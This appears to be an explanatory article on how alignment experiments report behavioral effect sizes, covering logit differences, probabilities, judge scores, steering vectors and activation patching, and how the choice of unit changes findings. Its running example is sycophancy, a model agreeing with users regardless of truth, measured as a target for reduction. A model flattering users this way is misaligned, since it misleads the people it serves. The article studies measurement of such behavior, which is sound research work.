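# Units and Scales of Behavioral Effect Sizes in Language Model Alignment Experiments

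## What is a behavioral effect size, and in what units is it reported?

A behavioral effect size is a number that measures how much a deliberate change to a language model, called an intervention, alters what the model does. In alignment research, the intervention may be fine-tuning the model, rewriting its instructions, attacking it with hostile prompts or altering its internal computation. Researchers compare the result with a baseline, which is the same model on the same prompts without the intervention. The field has no standard unit for the difference, and researchers cannot always convert one unit to another.

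Imagine an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is right. A team puts 200 questions to a chat model. In each one a user gives an opinion and offers two answers, A and B, one of which matches the opinion. The team then repeats the run while adding a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that should make sycophancy less likely. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all 200 questions give the same answer probabilities. The team could truthfully report any of these results:

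- The logit difference between the sycophantic and the honest answer fell by 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2.
- The probability of the sycophantic answer fell by 24 percentage points, from 69 to 45 percent.
- The log-probability of a written-out sycophantic reply fell by 0.15 per token.
- A judge comparing steered and unsteered replies side by side picked the steered one as less sycophantic in 64 percent of pairs, a win rate of 64 percent.
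- A judge scoring each reply alone, from 0 to 10 for sycophancy, gave an average of 3.2 instead of 4.1.

The first two lines express the same result in two ways. The other three come from separate measurements and can't be calculated from the first two. A reader who sees only the 1.0, or only the 0.9 points of judge score, has little idea whether the effect is large.

Published papers mix units in the same way. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear steering method with a curved one, and its main results table reports changes in answer probability in one block and changes in a judge's score out of 100 in another. For the linear method on a small Llama model, the entry for power-seeking is 16 percent, a shift in the probability of choosing an answer option, and the entry for rudeness is 85.7, a shift in the score on a rubric for free text. These figures can't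 be meaningfully compared, so they don't show that rudeness is five times as steerable as power-seeking. The table labels its two blocks clearly, but a reader could easily make that mistake because both sets of figures run up to 100 and sit a few lines apart.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a logit, a raw score that can be any real number, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

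p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of token k. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, because the constant cancels, so one cannot infer behavior from a single logit. Researchers therefore use the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer showing the behavior minus the logit of the answer not showing it.

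A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. It suits answers longer than one token. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. It compares these averages only within one answer format, because a letter and a written-out label do not share a scoring scale. The log-odds is log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the behavior.

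Despite its name, the "sycophancy logit" that Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) use in *Playing Devil's Advocate* is a difference between two log-probabilities. It equals the difference between the corresponding logits, because taking the log of the softmax subtracts the same amount from both. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in Llama 2, makes the same point. A change in a logit, however, does not convert to a fixed number of percentage points. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap activations between runs, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

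### Paired answers and steering vectors

Much of the evidence on steering comes from one experimental setup, which uses the Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions that Ethan Perez and colleagues released in 2022. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) describes more than 100 categories of prompts, each with 1,000 items that a language model wrote. Each item has a prompt and two possible answers, A and B or Yes and No, one of which matches the behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example for myopia, the preference for quick rewards. The prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the matching answer is the letter beside the 10 dollars. In a sycophancy item, the prompt contains a user's opinion, and the matching answer agrees with it.

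The usual intervention is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced it on Llama 2 Chat, a family of chat models from Meta. The procedure starts by writing out each question twice, once with the letter of the matching answer at the end and once with the other letter. The model processes both texts, and at the position of the letter the researchers record the residual stream, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter model). They subtract the second recording from the first. The two texts differ in a single token, so most of what they share cancels. The steering vector v is the average of these differences over N questions:

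v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, other answer)]

For sycophancy, N was 1,000. To steer the model, the researchers multiply v by a chosen number, the multiplier, and add the product to the same layer while the model runs. A positive multiplier should strengthen the behavior and a negative one should weaken it. They then record the average probability of the matching answer on 50 further questions. A judge also scores the model's free-text replies, and those scores do not always rise and fall with the answer probabilities.

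Papers that use CAA differ in ways that change the effect sizes they report. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the prompt, Tan and colleagues only at the last position, and Kelkar and colleagues at all positions. A vector built from A/B pairs may partly encode the answer letter itself, so Tan and colleagues randomized which letter stood for the behavior. Kelkar and colleagues showed each question in both orders because one of their models, Gemma 2 27B, has a 93 percent bias toward option A. Panickssery and colleagues looked for the best layer by measuring effects on the 50 test questions themselves, which tends to inflate the result.

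### Level, change and change per unit

A unit such as the logit or the percentage point can measure a level, a change or, when divided by another unit, a rate of change. In the imagined experiment, 0.8 and −0.2 are levels of the logit difference, and −1.0 is the change. If the team used a multiplier of −2, the rate is 0.5 logits per unit of multiplier. Statisticians count both the change and the rate as effect sizes. In *What are effect sizes and why we need them?*, Hedges (2007) gives a difference between group means and a regression coefficient as classic examples.

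Steering papers use their own terms for these quantities. Tan and colleagues call the level "propensity" and define "steerability" as the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit differences at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Braun uses "steering effect size" for the change in the logit difference between the unsteered and steered runs.

The choice of effect size measure can change the conclusion. When Panickssery and colleagues used a steering vector to change sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.54 at multiplier −1, 0.69 at the baseline and 0.62 at +1. Relative to the baseline, these are drops of 15 and 7 percentage points, so steering toward sycophancy also made the sycophantic answer less likely. But a straight line fitted to the three points slopes upward by 4 percentage points per unit of multiplier.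 Someone who saw only the slope would think the vector worked weakly in both directions, when it worked only in the negative direction.

Slopes also depend on what one unit of the multiplier represents. Kelkar and colleagues scale their vectors to length 1, then use multipliers of 2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are smaller. A slope per unit from that study therefore can't be compared directly with one from Llama 2.

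The same study reports its results in two units. Kelkar and colleagues tested vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic and Judge, that other researchers had extracted without sycophancy in mind. On Gemma, three critical roles achieved on average 68 percent of CAA's reduction in the logit difference. The Skeptic vector alone cut the sycophancy rate by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than CAA's 8.9. Both results are correct, but they differ in unit and in whether they describe three vectors or the best of them, so anyone quoting either figure should specify both.

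### Which arithmetic each scale permits

Whether it makes sense to average, subtract or divide such numbers depends on the kind of scale they form. The standard classification of scales comes from Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), its principle is that researchers should use only statistics that remain valid when they switch between equally legitimate representations, such as inches and centimetres for length.

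An ordinal scale gives only the order of items, as in Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals. Any renumbering that keeps the order is legitimate, so medians and percentiles are meaningful but differences are not. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal numerical differences represent equal differences in the quantity, and researchers may take means, standard deviations and differences. Because the zero is a convention, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or a count, has a true zero, which makes statements like "twice as much" meaningful.

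Stevens notes that calendar dates form an interval scale and periods of time a ratio scale. A single logit is similar to a date because its zero is arbitrary. The difference between two answers' logits is similar to a period. It is zero when the model gives both answers the same probability, and a shift of 2 is twice a shift of 1. Behavior rates, the share of runs in which a behavior occurs, are based on counts and also have a true zero.

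It is safest to treat judge scores as ordinal, because the step from 2 to 3 on a sycophancy rubric may not equal the step from 7 to 8. Stevens wrote that means on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal, though he granted that such means often lead to fruitful results. Some statisticians think even this is too strict. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that users of Stevens's scale types ignore long-standing criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. It is sensible to accept a change in the average judge score as evidence of an effect's direction, but to distrust any claim that an intervention "halved" the score.

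Saying that a score was halved is suspect because zero means different things in different rubrics. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses a power-seeking scale on which 0 means complete avoidance of power. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a sycophancy scale from 0 to 100, on which 0 means actively putting truth first, for instance by correcting the user's errors, and a neutral reply scores higher. Panickssery and colleagues describe their scale as 1 to 10 in the text but instruct the judge to score from 0 to 10.

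*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a study of steering models toward analogies, uses a judge to grade analogy quality, fluency and instruction-following from 1 to 5. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A fluent, relevant reply without any analogy gets 1, 5 and 5, for an overall score of about 2.1. Renumbering the grades from 0 to 4 loses no information, but the same reply then gets 0, 4 and 4, for an overall score of 0, the lowest possible. The result depends on the numbering because the harmonic mean requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, and these grades do not form one.

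The order of effects is more robust than their size. The judge in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) first scored replies one at a time and then compared them in pairs, and both methods gave much the same ranking of steering strengths. This agreement supports the ranking but doesn't establish how large the gaps between strengths are.

The table below describes levels. In every unit, a change of zero means no movement. The win rate already compares two models, and a value of 50 percent means no difference between them.

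| Unit | Range | What zero means | What it needs | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Any real number | No preference between the two answers | Logits or log-probabilities of both answer tokens | Steering tests with paired answers |
| Log-probability per token | Minus infinity to 0 | Certainty about every token | Token probabilities from the model | Answers of several tokens |
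| Answer probability (changes in percentage points) | 0 to 100 percent | The model never gives the answer | Token probabilities, or many samples | Multiple-choice tests |
| Behavior rate (changes in percentage points) | 0 to 100 percent | No run showed the behavior | Samples and a judge | Free-text replies and agent tasks |
| Attack success rate | 0 to 100 percent | No attempt drew out forbidden output | Attack prompts, samples and a rule for success | Tests of safeguards |
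| Win rate | 0 to 100 percent | The other model's response won every comparison | Paired responses and a judge | Comparing two models or methods |
| Judge score | Set by the rubric, such as 0–10, 1–5 or 0–100 | Whatever the rubric says; some scales have no zero | Samples and a judge with a rubric | Degree of a trait in free text |

### Estimates and estimands

An estimate is the number an experiment yields, and the estimand is the exact quantity the researcher wants to know. In the imagined experiment, 45 percent is an estimate from 200 questions. The estimand could be the probability that the steered model picks the agreeing answer on any question of that type. It could also be the share of real conversations in which the steered model flatters its user. The A/B questions don't measure that share, however many the team adds.

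Gao and colleagues found a case of this mismatch. They built CAA vectors from a dataset of social situations in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", and measured how far steering moved models toward the target label. The shift was 4.63 on their log-likelihood scale (interval 4.59 to 4.67). They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters, so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The shift was still 3.00 when measured by the original letters, but −0.33, slightly in the wrong direction, when measured by the labels' meaning. The first estimate was precise, but in this dataset most of it reflected a pull toward particular letters, which a reader would have mistaken for a change in the models' judgment of social norms. On another dataset, of everyday moral judgments, the shift followed the meaning more than the letter, so the problem has to be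 checked for each task.

The average effect over all prompts and the effect on a typical prompt are different estimands. Tan and colleagues found several datasets in which steering moved almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction. Braun therefore reports both the size of the effect and the fraction of prompts on which steering lowered the logit difference it should have raised.

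## How do logits, log-probabilities and probabilities convert into one another?

For a single prompt, you can convert exactly between logits, log-probabilities and probabilities if you know the baseline and how much probability the model gives to other possible answers. Averages over many prompts don't convert, because the same average in one unit can correspond to very different averages in another. Both facts follow from the softmax function.

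### From logits to odds

As noted earlier, a constant added to every logit cancels in the softmax. For a constant c, the algebra is:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(c)·exp(z_k) / [exp(c)·Σ_j exp(z_j)] = p(k)

A raw logit has no fixed zero, so a rise of 3 in one answer's logit changes that answer's probability only if the other logits do not all rise by the same amount.

Comparing two answers removes the problem. When one divides p(A) by p(B), the denominator of the softmax drops out, and taking logarithms gives the logit difference:

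p(A) / p(B) = exp(z_A − z_B)

log p(A) − log p(B) = z_A − z_B

The ratio p(A)/p(B) is the odds of A against B, so the logit difference is the log-odds between the two answers. A difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. If the model can only answer A or B, the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B))). This formula links the first two results of the imagined sycophancy experiment by converting a logit difference of 0.8 into a probability of 69 percent and −0.2 into 45 percent.

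Most models can also output tokens other than A and B. If p is the probability of A, the log-odds of A against everything else is log(p/(1−p)), which then differs from the log-odds of A against B. *Forbidden Facts* proves that adding c to one token's logit, with all other logits fixed, adds exactly c to that token's log-odds against everything else. For A, this holds because p/(1−p) equals exp(z_A) divided by the sum of the other tokens' exponentiated logits, and only the numerator changes. The logit difference between A and B also rises by c. But real interventions move many logits at once, and then the two quantities can change by different amounts.

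The two-answer formula can give a figure far above the right answer's actual probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The logit difference between the right answer, such as "Paris", and a matched wrong one, such as "Rome", averaged 6.85. The formula would convert this to 99.9 percent, but the average probability of the right answer was 49.0 percent, presumably because the model spread much of the rest over other words.

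*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) shows how the choice of tokens to normalize over can affect a conclusion. Bianco and Shiller asked the chat model Gemma 2 9B to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to maximize its points, and attached a described pleasure to choosing 2 or a described pain to choosing 3. They then steered the model along the difference between its average activations on pleasure and pain prompts, at strengths from −200 to 200. The correlation between steering strength and the probability of 2 was 0.94 when they normalized over 2 and 3 alone, but 0.20 when they normalized over the whole vocabulary. When they steered a single attention head, a small component that moves information between positions in the text, the correlations were 0.88 and −0.23.

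With 38 measurements, correlations as weak as 0.20 and −0.23 could easily arise by chance. The safest reading is that steering moved probability between the answers 2 and 3 without reliably making the model more likely to say 2. Bianco and Shiller prefer the two-answer probability because it isolates the decision they study. Someone who wants to know how often the model would say 2 needs its probability among all possible tokens.

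Several different tokens may express the same answer, so the answer's probability is the sum of theirs. Gemma, for example, can write 2 with or without a space or line break in front. Bianco and Shiller therefore added the exponentials of these tokens' logits and took the logarithm of the sum, which is equivalent to adding the probabilities. Averaging the logits would have given a different result.

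Dividing an answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options can weaken a correlation, even without an intervention on the model. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed individual multiple-choice questions across five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 percent of questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities preserved their rank order, so the rank correlations didn't change. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40 percent, because the probabilities of the wrong options also changed from model to model.

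### Temperature and the scale of logits

When a model generates text, the software can divide all its logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax, which divides every logit difference by the same number. A logit difference of 2 gives the first of two answers a probability of 88 percent at a temperature of 1, 98 percent at 0.5 and 73 percent at 2. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives the answer with the higher logit, however small the difference. Readers therefore need to know the temperature as well as the logit difference to work out how often a model will give an answer.

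Models also differ in how widely their logits spread. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied how Olmo, Llama and Qwen models answer multiple-choice questions. They reported both logits and probabilities, partly because different models often have different absolute logit scales. (They call the probabilities "probits", a word that has another meaning in statistics.)

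If model B's logits are always twice model A's, B behaves like A at half the temperature. A logit difference of 2 means odds of 7.4 to 1 in both models. But an intervention that adds 2 to the difference disturbs A more, because A's logit differences are normally smaller. Logit differences are therefore comparable across models as measures of odds, but much less so as measures of how strongly an intervention acted on the model.

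One remedy is to report the fraction of a known gap that an intervention closes. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, copied activations from one run of a model, the donor, into another, the base. They calculated

R = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_donor − LD_base)

where LD is the logit difference. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means that the patched run reached the donor's logit difference. If all of a model's logits double, R stays the same. The price is that R depends on the chosen donor and becomes unstable when the donor and base are close together. It also says nothing about how many answers changed.

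### The same shift from different baselines

Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 7.4 whatever the baseline. The resulting change in percentage points varies enormously.

| Baseline probability | Probability after adding 2 to the log-odds | Change in percentage points | Change in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | +0.6 | +1.99 |
| 1% | 6.9% | +5.9 | +1.94 |
| 27% | 73.2% | +46.2 | +1.00 |
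| 50% | 88.1% | +38.1 | +0.57 |
| 95% | 99.3% | +4.3 | +0.04 |

For a small shift, the change in probability is roughly p(1−p) times the change in log-odds. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50 percent and about 0.01 at 1 percent or 99 percent. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability most when it starts at about 27 percent, because the log-odds then go from −1 to 1, where the curve is steepest.

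Two papers can therefore report effects of 4 and 38 percentage points for interventions that changed the odds by the same factor. Percentage points are useful for measuring how many replies changed, and by that measure the second intervention had about nine times the effect. They are less useful for comparing the strength of two steering vectors, because they mostly reflect each model's starting probability.

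The choice of unit can reverse the order of two effects, as an experiment in *Forbidden Facts* shows. The researchers asked Llama 2 Chat which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, and told it not to say an irrelevant word. It answered "California" with 96.3 percent probability. When they added "from California" to the description of the assistant, this fell to 17.7 percent, apparently because some attention heads treated "California" as forbidden. The researchers then replaced these heads' activations with those from the original run. Replacing them in the most important head raised the probability to 37.3 percent, and replacing them in the top three raised it to 59.9 percent. The first head therefore added fewer percentage points than the next two combined (19.6 compared with 22.6), but it added more in natural log-odds (1.02 compared with 0.92).

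Whether the first head looks more important than the next two combined depends on the unit, even though all the figures come from the same three probabilities on one prompt. The first head contributed 19.6 percentage points and the next two together contributed 22.6, but in log-odds the first contributed 1.02 and the next two 0.92.

### Saturation near certainty

Log-probabilities avoid part of this problem. When p is small, 1−p is close to 1, so the log-probability and the log-odds change by almost the same amount, as the first two rows of the table show. The two diverge as p approaches 1, because a log-probability can't rise above 0. If a model already gives an answer 95 percent probability, the answer's log-probability can rise by only 0.05 nats.

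*Forbidden Facts* gives an extreme example. Raising a token's probability from 99 to 99.9999 percent requires adding 9.22 to its logit if the others stay fixed. The probability rises by less than 1 percentage point and the log-probability by 0.01 nats, so a very large change inside the model looks tiny in either unit. When the probability instead falls from 1 percent to 0.0001 percent (the paper prints one zero too many), the log-probability falls by almost as much as the logit, but the probability again changes by less than 1 percentage point.

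Whether such a change matters depends on how often the model faces the situation. In a million conversations, a model that behaves well 99 percent of the time fails about 10,000 times, and one that behaves well 99.9999 percent of the time fails about once. A sample of 200 replies is too small to tell these models apart reliably, and if all 200 are good, the estimated log-odds are infinite. Log-odds are most informative at extreme probabilities if researchers can read those probabilities directly from the model, but estimates from a small sample are least reliable there.

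The base of the logarithm also causes confusion. The same appendix of *Forbidden Facts* gives the shift from 99 to 99.9999 percent as 9.22 using natural logarithms (nats) and as about 4 using logarithms to base 10 ("dits"). In the main result, which is also in dits, forbidding the right answer changed its log-odds by −3.055 on average, so the odds fell by a factor of more than 1,000. A reader who mistook this figure for nats would think they fell by a factor of 21. The researchers kept only prompts on which the odds fell at least a hundredfold, so the average covers only facts with a strong effect.

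### Why averages do not convert

So far, each conversion has concerned one prompt. Experiments usually report averages, and these follow different rules.

Suppose a model shows some behavior with a probability of 1 percent on one prompt and 50 percent on another, and an intervention adds 2 to the log-odds on each. The probabilities become 6.9 and 88.1 percent, so their average rises from 25.5 to 47.5 percent. The log-odds of these averages are −1.07 and −0.10, a rise of only 0.97. Someone who calculated the effect from the published averages would therefore get less than half of the change on each prompt.

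The change in log-odds for a whole group need not be an average of the changes in its parts, even when every part changes by the same amount and the experiment has no bias. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. The change in average probability, however, is the average of the individual changes. The two prompts gained 5.9 and 38.1 percentage points, so the average probability rose by 22.0 points.

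Converting mean log-odds to a mean probability also fails. The mean log-odds of the two prompts rises from −2.30 to −0.30. The two-answer formula converts these to 9.1 and 42.6 percent, a gain of 33.5 points instead of the true 22.0. The mismatch disappears if all prompts have the same baseline and respond equally, which is why the imagined sycophancy experiment assumed 200 identical questions. It generally grows as the prompts become more varied.

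Even the direction of an effect can depend on the unit. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of a behavior from 95 to 99.9 percent on one prompt and lowers it from 60 to 30 percent on another. The log-odds rise by 3.96 on the first prompt and fall by 1.25 on the second, so they rise by 1.35 on average, but the average probability falls from 77.5 to 65.0 percent. The intervention would therefore appear to strengthen the behavior in a paper that reports the mean logit difference and to weaken it in one that reports the behavior rate. The logit average is positive because of the first prompt, on which the model was already nearly certain.

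These problems also affect measures built from averages, such as standardized mean differences calculated from log-odds and the steerability slopes of Tan and colleagues. Researchers can prevent most of the confusion by publishing the values for each prompt. The table lists what is required for each conversion.

| From | To | What the conversion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of an answer | Probability of that answer | Nothing more, for a single prompt |
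| Probability of an answer | Log-odds against everything else | Nothing more, for a single prompt |
| Logit difference | Probability among two answers | The temperature |
| Change in logit difference | Percentage points among two answers | The baseline and the temperature |
| Logit difference | Probability among all tokens | The total probability of the two answers |
| Average in one unit | Average in another | The values for every prompt |

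### When the unit changes the finding

Zhang and Nanda tested most directly how much the unit matters, using activation patching. They ran a model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saved its activations. They then ran it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", while replacing one part of its activations with the saved version. If this moved the answer back toward "Paris", that part had some role in producing the answer. They measured the shift as a change in both the probability of "Paris" and the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

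Their first experiment examined the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues (2022) that language models recall a fact while processing the last token of its subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL at every token, five neighboring layers at a time, and summed the effects across layers. The last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens when measured in probability, but 1.22 times when measured in logit difference.

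The researchers also corrupted the prompt with random noise instead of a different landmark. The ratios were then 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, so the last token mattered more by the first measure and less by the second. A reader who saw only the figure of 4.33 would think the evidence strongly favored the last token, and would miss that the 0.77 favors the other position. The experiment can't settle which unit is right, because nobody knows independently where GPT-2 XL recalls these facts. The shape of the softmax curve may partly explain the gap. Measuring in probability magnifies the effects of patches that move an answer across the steep middle of the curve and shrinks the others, so the largest effects stand out more.

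In a second experiment, the task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 small had found two attention heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that make the model worse at this, so Zhang and Nanda could check their results against it. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the mean. With the corrupted prompts, they detected both heads when they measured logit difference but missed 11.10 when they measured probability.

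The cause was that the original right answer had an average probability of only 3 percent in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Detection required a fall of 2.7 points, which would have left the probability at 0.3 percent, a tenth of its starting value. Head 11.10 missed this threshold even though it lowered the probability by 2.2 of the possible 3 points.

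The problem got worse under a stronger corruption, in which the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones. The original answer's probability in the corrupted run was 0.05 percent, and the researchers missed both heads when they measured effects in probability but still found them with logit difference. The same happened when they replaced only the first two names. Similarly, an alignment experiment that measures effects in percentage points has almost no room to detect further suppression of a behavior whose baseline is near zero.

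Relative changes in probability have the opposite weakness. Zhang and Nanda repeated an arithmetic experiment on GPT-J (6 billion parameters), using a measure from earlier research that divides the gain in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. The results peaked extremely sharply at certain layers because the denominator was usually tiny, which greatly magnified the differences between layers. On this measure, a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent scores 99, while a rise from 10 to 60 percent scores 5.

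Different units sometimes give similar results. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of vectors that steer models toward or away from refusing requests, compared its logit-difference results with those from a measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence and found marginal differences. This agreement is reassuring because Kullback–Leibler divergence compares whole probability distributions, so it can register changes outside the chosen pair of tokens.

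### The case for logit differences and its limits

*How to use and interpret activation patching*, by Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends calculating several measures and trusting the logit difference most when they conflict. Its reasoning is that each layer of a transformer adds its contribution to the residual stream, and the final logits are almost a linear function of the total. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but it can't easily add a fixed number of percentage points to a probability, because the logit change needed for that depends on what the other components contribute.

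If a component always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, then in a sentence with "John", "Mary" and "John" again, it adds 1 to the logit difference in favor of "Mary". This effect is the same whatever the rest of the model contributes, while the change in probability depends on those contributions. A component that raises the logits of all names equally leaves the logit difference unchanged, but it would raise the probability of "Mary" without helping the model choose between the two people.

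In the same guide's example, which uses GPT-2 medium and the location of the Eiffel Tower, the choice of measure can affect which layer seems to determine the answer. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15. Its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and its log-probability flattens out after layer 17.

Research on steering supports the idea that effects add in log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that a model represents concepts as directions that combine by addition. Under that assumption, adding a concept's direction with multiplier m changes the log-odds between that concept and its alternative by a·m, where a is a constant. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simplified model, where steering multiplies each token's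 probability by an exponential factor before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that log-odds respond almost linearly to small steering multipliers, but the response bends and can collapse when steering pushes activations outside their normal range. Changes in log-odds from separate interventions also add only approximately. *Forbidden Facts* patched components of Llama 2 one at a time and in groups. The sum of the individual changes was close to the joint effect for small groups but fell short of it for larger ones.

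The logit difference also has a flaw that probability lacks, because damaging the model can raise it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted prompt usually makes the model confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the model gives "Rome" 80 percent and "Paris" 0.1 percent, so the logit difference ("Paris" minus "Rome") is −6.7. If damage flattens the distribution until both words have 0.002 percent, the difference rises to 0. This looks like a strong recovery, although "Paris" has become fifty times less likely and the model now produces nonsense. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's own logit or log-probability to see which of the two moved.

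Thavarasa and Sukumar tested how models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They counted a patch as flipping the answer only if the two permitted answers together kept at least 30 percent of the probability. Under this criterion, random vectors of matched size produced flips in only about 2 percent of cases. The 30 percent threshold is a judgment call, but the researchers fixed it before running the experiments. Any study that reports a two-answer measure could also report the combined probability of the two answers with little extra work.

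The mechanistic argument for using logit differences is strongest when researchers want to find out which parts of a model do what, and weaker when they want to know how a model will behave. Heimersheim and Nanda note that accuracy is in some sense what people care about, and that it suits experiments that test a finished explanation. An alignment team deciding whether to deploy a steering vector needs to know how much it changes behavior rates, and can use the logit difference to explain why that change is large on some prompts and small on others.

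### Exact-match accuracy

Some evaluations count an answer as correct only if every token is right, which turns smooth changes in per-token accuracy into steep changes in the score. If each token is correct independently with probability p, an answer of L tokens is correct with probability p^L. For a 20-token answer, raising per-token accuracy by 5 points, from 90 to 95 percent, raises the exact-match rate by about 24 points, from 12 to 36 percent.

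This arithmetic was central to a debate about whether larger models suddenly acquire new abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, found that more than 92 percent of the claimed sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large benchmark, appeared under two measures, exact match and one that gave credit only when the correct option had the highest probability. When they rescored the same arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements.

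Later research showed that the choice of measure explains only part of the pattern. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found tipping points on two multiple-choice benchmarks after replacing accuracy with continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined addition models that differed only in their random starting conditions. The models' results fell into separate clusters, even when the researchers scored each answer by its worst per-token loss instead of exact match.

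A smooth measure can also give a high score to a badly wrong answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. Counted by token, this is a single error, but the answer is off by 7,000. A jump in exact-match accuracy after an intervention is ambiguous on its own. Per-token log-probabilities for the same answers can show whether the model changed abruptly or changed gradually until its answers counted as exact matches.

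## Do effects on answer tokens match effects on whole responses?

Effects on answer tokens don't reliably predict effects on whole responses. When researchers measured the effects of steering on both, the two measurements agreed for some behaviors and models, but for others they differed greatly in size, and sometimes one rose while the other fell. The disagreement comes partly from how researchers score long texts and partly from the multiple-choice format, where making the letter A or the word "Agree" more likely can look like a change in behavior.

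### Scoring a whole response

To score a written-out reply, researchers usually feed the model the prompt followed by the reply, and record the probability it gives to each token of the reply in turn. The log-probability of reply y after prompt x is the sum over its tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

This sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model, sampling at a temperature of 1, would write exactly that text. Nearly every token lowers the sum, so long replies tend to score lower than short ones. Researchers can correct for length by dividing the sum by the number of tokens or bytes (in plain English text, one byte is one character). The average per byte is better for comparing models, because different models split the same text into different tokens. Another correction subtracts the reply's log-probability after a neutral prompt without the question,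 so that a stock phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common everywhere.

These choices change how large an effect looks. Suppose steering raises a reply's log-probability by 0.08 nats per token, which is 8 nats over 100 tokens. The same change makes each token about 8 percent more likely on average and the whole reply about 3,000 times as likely. Neither figure is a behavior rate. If the reply's log-probability rose from −100 to −92, the model would still almost never write it word for word. A behavior rate is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that show the behavior, and one reply's probability is not enough to calculate it.

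A small change per token can accompany a large change in task performance. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied CAA to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6 percent on average. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so this is a rise of roughly 0.06 nats per token. Under the same interventions, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems that the models solve in writing, fell by 10 percentage points on average. The test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 conditions.

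Normalization can also change which of two replies a model seems to prefer. The table compares two replies to a user who writes, "My business plan is ready, isn't it?" The first has 4 tokens and 28 bytes, and the second has 9 tokens and 25 bytes. The log-probabilities are invented.

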